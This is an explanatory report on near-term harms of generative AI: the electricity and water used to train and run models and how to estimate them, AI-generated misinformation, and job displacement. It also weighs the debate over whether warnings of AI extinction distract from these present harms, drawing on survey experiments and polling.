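# Near-Term Harms of Generative AI: Measuring and Governing Its Environmental Footprint, Misinformation and Job Displacement

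## The three harms and the terms needed to discuss them

Generative AI refers to models that produce text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. OpenAI made the technology familiar with ChatGPT, a chatbot it launched in November 2022, and competitors such as Google's Gemini followed. Running these models takes electricity and water. Some of what they produce is false, and some people use them to deceive. Employers have also begun to give models work that they used to pay people to do, which may change whom they hire. Commentators often call these harms "near-term" because they come from systems already in use rather than from more powerful ones that companies may build later.

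### How generative AI works

Most chatbots are built on a language model, which *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines as a system trained to predict how likely a token is, given the text around it. A token is the unit of text a model processes, roughly three quarters of an English word. A short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word splits into several. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. A 300-word answer takes about 400 of these rounds, so a longer answer takes more computation. Most image generators instead start from random noise and refine it over many passes, but they too repeat a large computation to produce a single result.

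Nothing in that loop checks whether the text is true. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, traces part of the misinformation problem to this. Statistical methods that learn which words tend to follow which are poorly suited to separating correct statements from incorrect ones. Developers have since added web search and further training that rewards correct answers, which reduces the errors but does not eliminate them.

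A model's output depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. Training is the computation that sets the parameters. The developer feeds in a very large body of text, compares the model's prediction for each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right prediction more likely. Further rounds of training then refine the model for particular uses, such as answering questions. The developer does all this before releasing a model and starts again for each new one.

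Training also happens far more often than a count of released models would suggest, because developers try out many versions. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing, the handling of human language by computer), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) counted 4,789 separate training jobs over about six months in the logs for one fairly modest research system.

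Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The parameters stay fixed, and one request uses very few resources compared with a training run, but requests continue for as long as the product is on sale. Bender and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that inference for a widely used model might use far more resources than training in the long run. Weidinger and colleagues expected the same, based on pre-ChatGPT statements by two vendors, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia, that inference made up 80 to 90 per cent of machine-learning work, though they warned that robust data was lacking.

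Since then, the energy needed for a single request has come to vary enormously. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which over 100 experts contributed, describes how developers now let models use extra computing power on intermediate steps before giving a final answer. An agent is a system in which a model takes many steps on its own to finish one task, and each step requires more inference. Asked to repair a fault in a program, an agent may open the files, change some code, run the tests, process the error messages and try again. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can each take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. A figure for "one AI request" therefore means little unless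 it specifies the kind of request.

### What a data centre does with electricity and water

Training and inference both take place mostly in data centres, which are buildings full of computer servers. Nearly all the electricity the servers' chips use turns into heat. The chips fail if that heat isn't removed, so some of the building's power goes to fans, pumps and chillers. AI makes cooling harder by packing more computing into less space. The IEA expects that by 2027 a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

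Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, which carries off the heat. Withdrawal is the water a site takes from a river, an aquifer or the public mains. Consumption is the part the site does not return, mostly because that water has evaporated. A site that withdraws less water but returns almost none of it may matter more to a dry town than one that withdraws a lot and consumes little.

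Some of a data centre's environmental harm occurs far away, at the power stations that supply it. These stations also use water, and they produce most of the carbon emissions unless the operator runs gas-fired generators on site, as a number of American developers now plan to do. The same request to the same model can therefore have quite different environmental effects depending on where the computation runs.

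### Misinformation, displacement and catastrophic scenarios

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it, and disinformation is misinformation meant to deceive. A chatbot that invents a court case when a lawyer asks for a real one produces misinformation by mistake. A political operator who has a model write a thousand posts under invented names is spreading disinformation, and the model is doing what its user asked. Weidinger and colleagues rightly put the two under separate headings. More accurate models would invent fewer court cases but would not stop the operator.

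Displacement is a fall in the demand for people to do certain work because AI does it. It can happen through layoffs or reduced hiring. For example, a company might use a chatbot to answer customer emails and, without laying anyone off, stop replacing staff who leave. This is displacement even though no layoff notice records it, and it affects people who never worked there but might otherwise have been hired. Job cuts caused by falling sales or rising interest rates are not displacement in this sense.

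Displacement is only one of the effects AI may have on work. Weidinger and colleagues also worried that people who keep their jobs would find them worse. For instance, customer-service staff might spend the day checking a model's answers at a faster pace and with less say over how they work.

A catastrophic scenario is an outcome in which AI causes human extinction, lasting loss of human control, or deaths on a mass scale. The term applies regardless of how likely the outcome is. It excludes harms such as a higher electricity bill, a faked recording of a candidate, or a trainee job that a firm never advertises, however much they matter to the people affected.

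### How the three harms came to be grouped

Of the three harms, energy use came first. In 2019 Strubell and colleagues estimated the carbon emissions from training several language models. They sampled the power the chips drew during training, multiplied it by the training times the models' developers had reported, added an allowance for cooling, and converted the total using average emissions for American electricity. Training one large translation model emitted 192 pounds of carbon dioxide. The paper's largest figure, 626,155 pounds, or about five times what a car emits over its lifetime, came from an unusual procedure, an automated search for a better design of that kind of model. Two years later Bender and colleagues used these findings in a wider criticism of ever larger models. They urged developers to consider environmental impact and financial cost first, and objected that the communities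 most exposed to climate change were the least likely to benefit from the models. They also warned that readers mistake fluent machine text for meaningful statements.

Later in 2021 Weidinger and colleagues included all three harms in a list of 21 risks, giving misinformation its own area and grouping environmental harm with automation. They marked environmental harm as "observed" and harm to jobs as only "anticipated", and they left out any risk that depends on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In 2023 the division between present harms and more speculative risks became a public dispute, as critics charged that warnings of extinction distracted from present problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reject that charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database built from earlier classifications,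 used a later version of Weidinger and colleagues' list as a starting framework. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel covered economic, environmental and information effects together in its first report, according to UN News (2026). Bengio and colleagues, however, dropped environmental impacts from their 2026 edition, which concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capability, while keeping chapters on manipulation and the labour market.

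### Judging a claim about one of the harms

When the early papers appeared, few people outside research had used a language model. By late 2026 more than a billion have. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion monthly users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). These figures can't be added together because they cover different periods and many people use both products. Use is also very uneven. Bengio and colleagues put it above half the population in some countries and probably below a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

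The number of users is a poor measure of harm because one weekly user may ask for a recipe while another keeps agents running all day. Token counts track the amount of computing more closely. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the channel connecting other companies' software to Google's models was carrying nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, up 40 per cent in three months and equivalent to about 24 billion English words a minute. But even a perfect token count would not show how much of the text was false or replaced someone's paid work.

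Anyone evaluating a claim about these harms needs to know how large the harm is, how much of it would have happened without AI, and who can reduce it and at what cost.

The size of a harm depends on what one counts and at what scale. A data centre that barely shows in national statistics can be a rural utility's biggest customer, and a thousand fake images that no one looked at may do less damage than one that reached a whole electorate. Even a good measurement does not settle how much harm is too much. Weidinger and colleagues call deciding what level of environmental harm is justified an open challenge, and they point to cost-benefit analysis as one approach. Their survey leaves out the benefits of language models, so it cannot show whether those benefits outweigh the harms.

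People skip the question of what AI adds more often than the other two, perhaps because answering it requires guessing about a world without the technology. The 2021 list notes that several of its risks are neither new nor exclusive to language models. Data centres handled email, banking and video streaming long before chatbots, so their total electricity use overstates AI's share. According to the IEA, electricity demand in 2025 grew by 17 per cent across all data centres and by 50 per cent in AI-focused ones. The second figure is closer to what generative AI adds, though some AI-focused centres also run older kinds of AI that don't generate content.

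The baseline for AI-generated misinformation is misinformation written by people. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content. If the two are equally effective, a propagandist who replaces hired writers with a model can produce more messages for less money, but each message is no more effective. The extra messages add harm only where they reach people who would not otherwise have seen a similar falsehood.

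Before ChatGPT existed, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had already projected that customer-service employment would fall by 2029 as companies automated the work. Attributing the whole drop to generative AI would therefore include a decline that forecasters expected without it. The bureau also projected rapid growth in demand for translators despite improving translation software, so generative AI could have displaced translators even if the number of translation jobs stayed flat.

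Different actors can address each harm. A developer can build a more efficient model, a social media platform can label or remove fakes, an employer can retrain staff, and governments can press all of them to act. Weidinger and colleagues advise looking at where a harm originates, but add that the origin is not a perfect guide to the remedy. Remedies can also have unexpected side effects. In one of their examples, measures against toxic language made a model work less well for some social groups.

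Greater efficiency can also encourage more consumption, which offsets the energy saved. If training takes less energy, developers may train larger models, a pattern economists call Jevons' paradox after the nineteenth-century writer who described it for coal. Something similar may be happening with inference. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while the electricity use of AI-focused data centres has kept rising because more people use the models, and use them for more demanding tasks. A rule that only required models to be efficient would not limit total consumption.

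## Checking whether the case for action depends on catastrophic risk

A city council can decide whether to pay for retraining without settling whether AI will one day cause human extinction, a question it cannot answer. It can ask whether the retraining would be worth its cost even if it did nothing to make a catastrophe less likely. If so, people who disagree about extinction can still vote for it. Most other measures against present harms can be judged the same way.

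### The independence condition

Let *B* be the dollar value of the present harm that a measure prevents, and *c* its dollar cost. The case for the measure does not depend on catastrophic risk if *B* > *c* when we count any effect on catastrophe as zero.

Someone who expects a catastrophe might object that it would cut the benefit off, since retraining is no use to people who die before they find new jobs. Let *p* be the probability that a catastrophe arrives after the council has spent the money but before anyone benefits. The expected benefit falls, and the condition becomes:

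(1 − *p*)*B* > *c*

Suppose a programme costs $20 million and prevents $30 million of harm unless a catastrophe occurs. Its expected benefit is $27 million if the chance of catastrophe, *p*, is 10 per cent, $24 million if it is 20 per cent, and $15 million if it is 50 per cent. The expected benefit exceeds the cost only when *p* is below one third.

These figures are illustrative, but they show how much the result depends on the margin between benefit and cost. A programme that prevents $21 million of harm for the same $20 million fails once *p* reaches about 5 per cent. One that returns ten times its cost passes at any *p* below 90 per cent, so its supporters have little need to discuss *p*.

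The formula also assumes that the council pays everything up front. But many measures cost money each year and prevent harm in the same year, as when a platform employs staff to remove faked recordings. A catastrophe would end both the spending and the benefit, so *p* reduces the expected value of each by the same proportion and doesn't affect which is larger.

### Where the condition is less reliable

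Measures that take a long time to pay back are more sensitive to *p*, because there are more years in which a catastrophe could interrupt them. A power line may take decades to repay its cost, while removing a faked recording of a candidate has most of its effect before polling day. The table below spreads the $30 million benefit of the same $20 million measure over different periods, assuming a constant yearly risk and no discounting of future money. The last column uses a risk of 10 per cent per decade, or about 1 per cent a year. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems act as intended, puts the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent.

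| How the $30 million arrives | Yearly risk below which the measure passes | Expected benefit at a risk of 10 per cent per decade |
|---|---|---|
| All of it after one year | 33% | $29.7 million |
| $3 million a year for 10 years | 7.5% | $28.3 million |
| $1 million a year for 30 years | 2.8% | $25.6 million |

All three versions pass at 10 per cent per decade. At 50 per cent per decade, the thirty-year version fails and the ten-year version only just passes. So the risk of catastrophe alone rules out a measure with a reasonable margin only if the estimate of that risk is very pessimistic or the measure is slow. Ordinary discounting, which often reduces future benefits by a few per cent a year, would lower the value of the thirty-year version more than Hubinger's 10 per cent does.

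A measure that itself changes the probability of catastrophe needs another term. If it lowers that probability by *d*, and a catastrophe would cost *L*, the condition is roughly:

(1 − *p*)*B* + *dL* > *c*

Because *L* is enormous, even a tiny *d* can outweigh the other terms. If *L* is $1 trillion, far less than most people would put on human extinction, reducing the risk by one in 100,000 is worth $10 million, which equals the programme's margin in the worked case. The term can also be negative. A subsidy for more efficient chips might save electricity but also make it cheaper to train dangerous systems, and increasing the risk by one in 100,000 would cancel the margin.

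Nobody can measure *d* that finely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems may make other threats to humanity worse, and proposes ways this could happen, but leaves estimates of likelihood to later research. It seems sensible to calculate the present benefit, *B*, by itself and then say whether *dL* would probably increase or reduce the total, because adding a guessed *dL* to a measured *B* would make the answer depend on the guess.

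The size of *B* also depends on how fast AI improves, even if no catastrophe follows. More capable models can do more of people's work and produce more convincing fakes, and people use them more. Suppose the retraining programme's benefit is $30 million under slow progress, with no chance of catastrophe, and $60 million under fast progress, with a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would eliminate the benefit. The expected benefit under fast progress is then $48 million, so someone who expects fast progress has more reason to fund the programme, despite also being more worried about extinction. Fast progress may reduce *B* for other measures, because software that detects this year's fake images, for example, may miss next year's.

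### The dispute over which risks come first

A measure can pass the test and still lose out to a better one, because budgets and legislators' time are limited. Much of the public argument since 2023 has been about this competition, and people on different sides have often talked as if attention to either near-term or catastrophic harm must come at the expense of the other.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter cited the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, whose authors objected. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, issued through DAIR, the research institute Timnit Gebru founded, describes the harms of AI as "real and present" and attributes them to the people and companies deploying it.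 According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the authors listed worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

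The journal *Nature* made a similar argument that year in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial as blaming the doomsday narrative for encouraging countries to race each other and for letting a narrow group of technology executives dominate the discussion of regulation.

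The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the best-known text on the other side, a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include leading researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement's wording does not rank extinction above other harms from AI, though people often treat it as a demand to put catastrophe first. The press release adds that it is "crucial" to address the harms people already feel.

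A reply the next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), questioned whether the threat was as pressing as war or climate change. It argued that industry leaders should shut down their data centres at once if they believed their current or next systems might kill everyone. This is a fair challenge to the signatories' consistency, but a weaker argument against preparing. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, had pointed out that the public wasn't paying attention to pandemics before COVID-19 either.

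In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) makes a more general case against dismissing extinction. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which has about three serious accidents a year among some 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone. By that standard, *Nature*'s editors needed to show far more than that extinction was improbable.

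One objection is that the principle would forbid almost anything if someone claimed it might lead to a large enough disaster. Price accepts this in general but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The force of this reply depends on how much weight those estimates deserve, and he admits that experts must extract them from imprecise and contested judgements. Even if he is right, his principle supports spending on catastrophic risk, but not cutting anything that passes the independence test. Price himself wants a research community that covers both.

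Several other writers also reject the choice, but for different reasons:

- Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, in *Bridging the gap* (2021), borrow the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people back the same policy without agreeing on why.
- Henrik Sætra and John Danaher, in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), are among those Price cites for the view that limited time and money call for a joined-up approach.
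- Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two types of AI existential risk*, distinguishes a sudden catastrophe from one that builds up as smaller harms gradually weaken a society.
- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and recommend policies that make institutions more resilient whichever forecast turns out to be right.

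Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, are closer to Kasirzadeh, arguing that work on current problems could also help prevent extinction.

Kasirzadeh gives people who worry about extinction a reason to care about misinformation, but if someone supports a measure *only* for that reason, their case for it depends on catastrophic risk again (*dL* in the notation above). Stix and Maas's approach avoids this problem because one supporter can count *B* and another *dL*. However, the two supporters may agree only until they have to choose between measures.

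### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Swoboda and colleagues break the critics' charge of distraction into steps. The critics claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. They claim that these effects draw attention away from current harms.

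The philosophers find most of the steps poorly supported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Politicians also kept working on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

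This shows that extinction warnings did not stop action on present harms, but it can't show how much more governments would have done without them. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. They also concede that the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain emphasised existential risk, though they consider this natural for an international meeting. One of them, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, so critics may want evidence from other researchers.

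#### The survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether the claim holds for individual opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not affect the results.

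Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As intended, the extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from *immediate* harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the effect on those ratings. The adjusted P-value allows for the number of tests the researchers ran, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as statistically significant.

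| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is negative. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the result narrowly missed significance after adjustment. This is roughly the effect we would expect if reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms. The larger third study did not replicate the drop. Its published figures give a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4,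 so a drop as large as the second study's is unlikely.

However, the third study did not repeat the second exactly, so a small distraction effect in some settings remains possible. It had no British participants, and it asked each person to rate existential harms, immediate harms and benefits, whereas each person in the second study rated just one statement from each category. Overall, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

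The experiments have a more basic limitation as a test of priorities, because participants could give both kinds of harm high ratings. Legislative committees and foundations have to divide limited time and money between them. Similarly, a newspaper that runs a story about extinction may leave out one about a data centre. The experiments didn't test the effect of that choice, because the control group read nothing. They also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and constant coverage over months might affect opinions differently.

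*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, makes the same distinction. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against the claim that individuals are distracted from present harms, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more cautious than the title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

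#### Which warnings move people

People may care about both near-term and catastrophic harms but act on only one. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would do most to get them to act, for example by writing to a politician or adding their name to a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

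Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about children performed the most consistently across different wordings. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain, which makes it harder to turn worry about displacement into support for a policy.

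The forced choice stops people from calling every message important, but it measures only how the messages rank against one another. A message could rank first and still persuade hardly anyone to sign a petition. The test also included no messages about electricity, water or misinformation, so it covers only job displacement among the three harms in this report.

The researchers work for campaign and policy organisations, and they take extinction risk seriously. They recommend talking about jobs and children partly because they think public pressure on those subjects will produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. Concern about present harms would then build support for action on extinction, which reverses the usual accusation that extinction risk distracts from present harms. This strategy might also produce poor policy, because a campaign that focuses on jobs to persuade the public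 has no particular reason to choose the measure that helps displaced workers most.

#### The surge of September 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues had also argued that three years of prominent extinction warnings had failed to mobilise the public. Ten months after they published, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, posted a resignation message on X saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported over 110 million views by the next day, and Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million a day later. Hubinger gave his estimate in response to the post. According to Axios, millions of people had just learned that AI researchers routinely discuss odds of catastrophe of 10 or 20 per cent, or far higher.

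The message test's result may still be accurate for what it measured. Viewing a post takes much less effort than contacting a representative, and a warning from an insider who has just resigned may be more convincing than a sentence in a survey.

Critics soon renewed the charge of distraction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued on 14 September that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages the public to ignore data centres and military AI while executives get rich. Ten days later Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), pointed to the use of unreliable systems in war and health care. Both writers used a news story about extinction to discuss present harms, the opposite of what they feared. Two opinion pieces are thin evidence, though, and other coverage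 may have focused on extinction instead.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey from 18 to 21 September, found that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Yet they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others, and more of them expected AI to do harm than good in their daily lives. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64 per cent of Americans held that view in early October.

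Six weeks after Coxon's post, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found that a majority opposed more data centres. A very large surge of attention to extinction therefore did not eliminate this present concern, which fits what Hoes and Gilardi found with headlines. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because everyone experienced the same surge, and opposition might have been higher without it. Respondents' motives are also unclear. Some people oppose data centres because of their electricity bills, while others may now oppose them because they fear what the computers will be used to build.

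## Measuring the electricity used to train a model and to run it

The electricity used for one AI request is usually measured in watt-hours (Wh). A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, so a 10-watt light bulb uses one in six minutes. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household bills, and a million kilowatt-hours make a gigawatt-hour (GWh), a convenient unit for training runs. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected published estimates for a short chatbot answer, which ranged from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of about 100, even after adjustment to a common basis. Much of the difference comes from what people counted and what they asked the model to do.

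### Estimating a training run

Companies seldom publish the electricity a training run used, so outsiders have to estimate it. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, give the standard approximation: power multiplied by running time and by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.1 means that cooling and other overheads add 10 per cent. For a run on many identical chips, the estimate becomes:

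energy = chips × hours × power per chip × PUE

An estimate of the power used per chip has to include the chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use*, an analysis by a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the maximum draw of a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1,275 watts per chip. The H100 is rated at 700 watts, so using the rating alone would leave out almost half the total.

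Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips for 90 days, at 1.2 kW per chip, in a building with a PUE of 1.1. The run takes 108 million chip-hours and uses about 143 GWh. That adds 1.4 Wh to each request if the model handles 100 billion requests, or 0.14 Wh if it handles a trillion. A service that handles a billion requests a day would reach 100 billion in just over three months and a trillion in a little under three years, so training's share of each request's electricity depends heavily on how soon the developer replaces the model.

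Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh, compared with 143 GWh for the illustrative run. Epoch AI multiplied the chip's 700 watts by 2.03 to include the rest of the hardware and by 1.2 for PUE, then took three quarters of the result because chips rarely draw their full power throughout a run. This gives 1.28 kW per chip, including cooling, close to the 1.32 kW in the illustrative run. Nearly all the difference in electricity use therefore comes from the number of chip-hours, which is also the least certain input. Epoch AI inferred that number from xAI's statements about Grok 4 and its predecessor, and describes those statements as often vague.

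Earlier training runs were smaller. Epoch AI reports that training models comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o took 20 to 25 megawatts for around three months, which comes to roughly 43 to 54 GWh.

All these figures cover only the final run. Kim and colleagues note that the total can change greatly if it includes failed runs, data preparation and searches for good settings. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development spending on computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If energy use were proportional to spending, the illustrative model's figures would rise from 143 GWh to more than 570 GWh in total, and from 1.4 Wh to more than 5.7 Wh per request. Attributing all of that energy to one model would overstate its share, though, because developers also use what they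 learn from experiments to build the next model.

The formula also leaves out the energy used to make the chips, which Epoch AI thinks is probably much less than the energy used to run them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's AI chips, drew an average of 2.7 gigawatts in 2023, in the same range as the power needed to run the AI chips it made that year. But much of TSMC's electricity went into other products, and an AI chip runs for several years.

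An estimate of training emissions can be badly wrong if it assumes a different computation from the one that ran. In the best-known estimate, from 2019, Strubell and colleagues calculated that an automated search for a model design emitted as much carbon as five cars do over their lifetimes. Two years later, researchers led by Google's David Patterson, who could consult the people behind the search, reported that the true figure was about 88 times lower. The 2019 calculation had assumed that the search trained full-size models, but it had tested its designs on a much smaller one. Google had also used more efficient chips and data centres than the calculation assumed. By 2021, many people were quoting "five cars" as the emissions from training a typical language model, which Strubell and colleagues had never claimed.

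### Four choices behind a figure for one request

Measuring the electricity used to run a model starts with choosing a functional unit, the piece of work that a figure describes. "One query" is too vague, even for a single model, because electricity use varies with the length of the input. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used about 0.3 Wh to answer a short typed question. Attaching a 10,000-token document, about the length of a long magazine article, raises the estimate to 2.5 Wh, and attaching a 100,000-token document raises it to almost 40 Wh.

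The measurement boundary is the list of things an energy figure counts. A narrow one includes only the AI chips. A wider one adds the server's ordinary processors and memory, the machines kept idle in case demand jumps, and the building's cooling. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, metered a server with two recent Nvidia chips and found that readings from the chips alone missed 41 to 45 per cent of the server's energy use, excluding building cooling. Metering the wrong machine can cause a larger error. Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, tested an agent program that ran separately from the model it called, and found that the program accounted for only about 5 per cent of the energy.

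The conditions of a measurement matter as much as the instruments. Commercial services process requests in batches. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and it can use one fetch for many requests. When Luo and colleagues increased the load on their server from one request a second to 16, the chips' power draw rose by about a fifth, but the energy per token fell by more than two thirds. A laboratory that tests one request at a time will therefore measure a high energy use per token. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, calculate that estimates based on such conditions overstate the energy use of a commercial service by 4 to 20 times. The researchers all work for Microsoft, which sells AI services, but their calculation uses public data on open models.

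Finally, a report can summarise the energy used per query as a median or a mean. The median is the energy used by the query in the middle, while the mean is the total energy divided by the number of queries. A few very long queries raise the mean a lot but hardly change the median. In Oviedo and colleagues' simulation of large models, the median for an ordinary query is 0.31 Wh, but serving a billion ordinary queries takes 0.73 GWh, a mean of 0.73 Wh each. Part of the gap is an allowance for networking, spare machines and uneven demand, but the mean is still about 0.56 Wh without it. If one query in ten is a long reasoning query, the total rises to 1.7 GWh, although the middle query is still a short one. The median is therefore useful for describing a typical query, but multiplying it by the number of queries underestimates the total.

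### Google's measurement of its own service

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, had what outside researchers lack: power readings from the machines that serve a major chatbot. They studied text prompts to Google's Gemini app in May 2025. For every machine assigned to one of the app's models, including the small models that sort and route prompts, they recorded its power and how long it was in use or idle. They then calculated:

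- total energy = machine power × assigned time × PUE, summed over all machines and hours
- overhead = machine power × assigned time × (PUE − 1), summed in the same way
- idle energy = idle power × idle time, also summed
- active energy = total energy − overhead − idle energy

They split the active energy between the AI chips and the rest of the server according to how much power each drew. They then divided each component's energy by the number of prompts to get the energy per prompt.

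| Component | Wh for the median text prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 | 58% |
| Server processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 | 100% |

The researchers also calculated a narrower figure, 0.10 Wh, to show what a typical laboratory benchmark would have found. Unlike the main figure, it counts only the working AI chips and uses only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. Limiting the data centres alone lowers the chips' energy from 0.14 to 0.10 Wh. Anyone comparing Google with a rival should check which figure matches the rival's method.

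The study leaves out training, data storage, the internet connection and the user's own device. It covers only text, not images or video. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, criticizes the study for also omitting basic facts about the median prompt, such as how many tokens it contained and which model answered it. Outsiders cannot check the readings.

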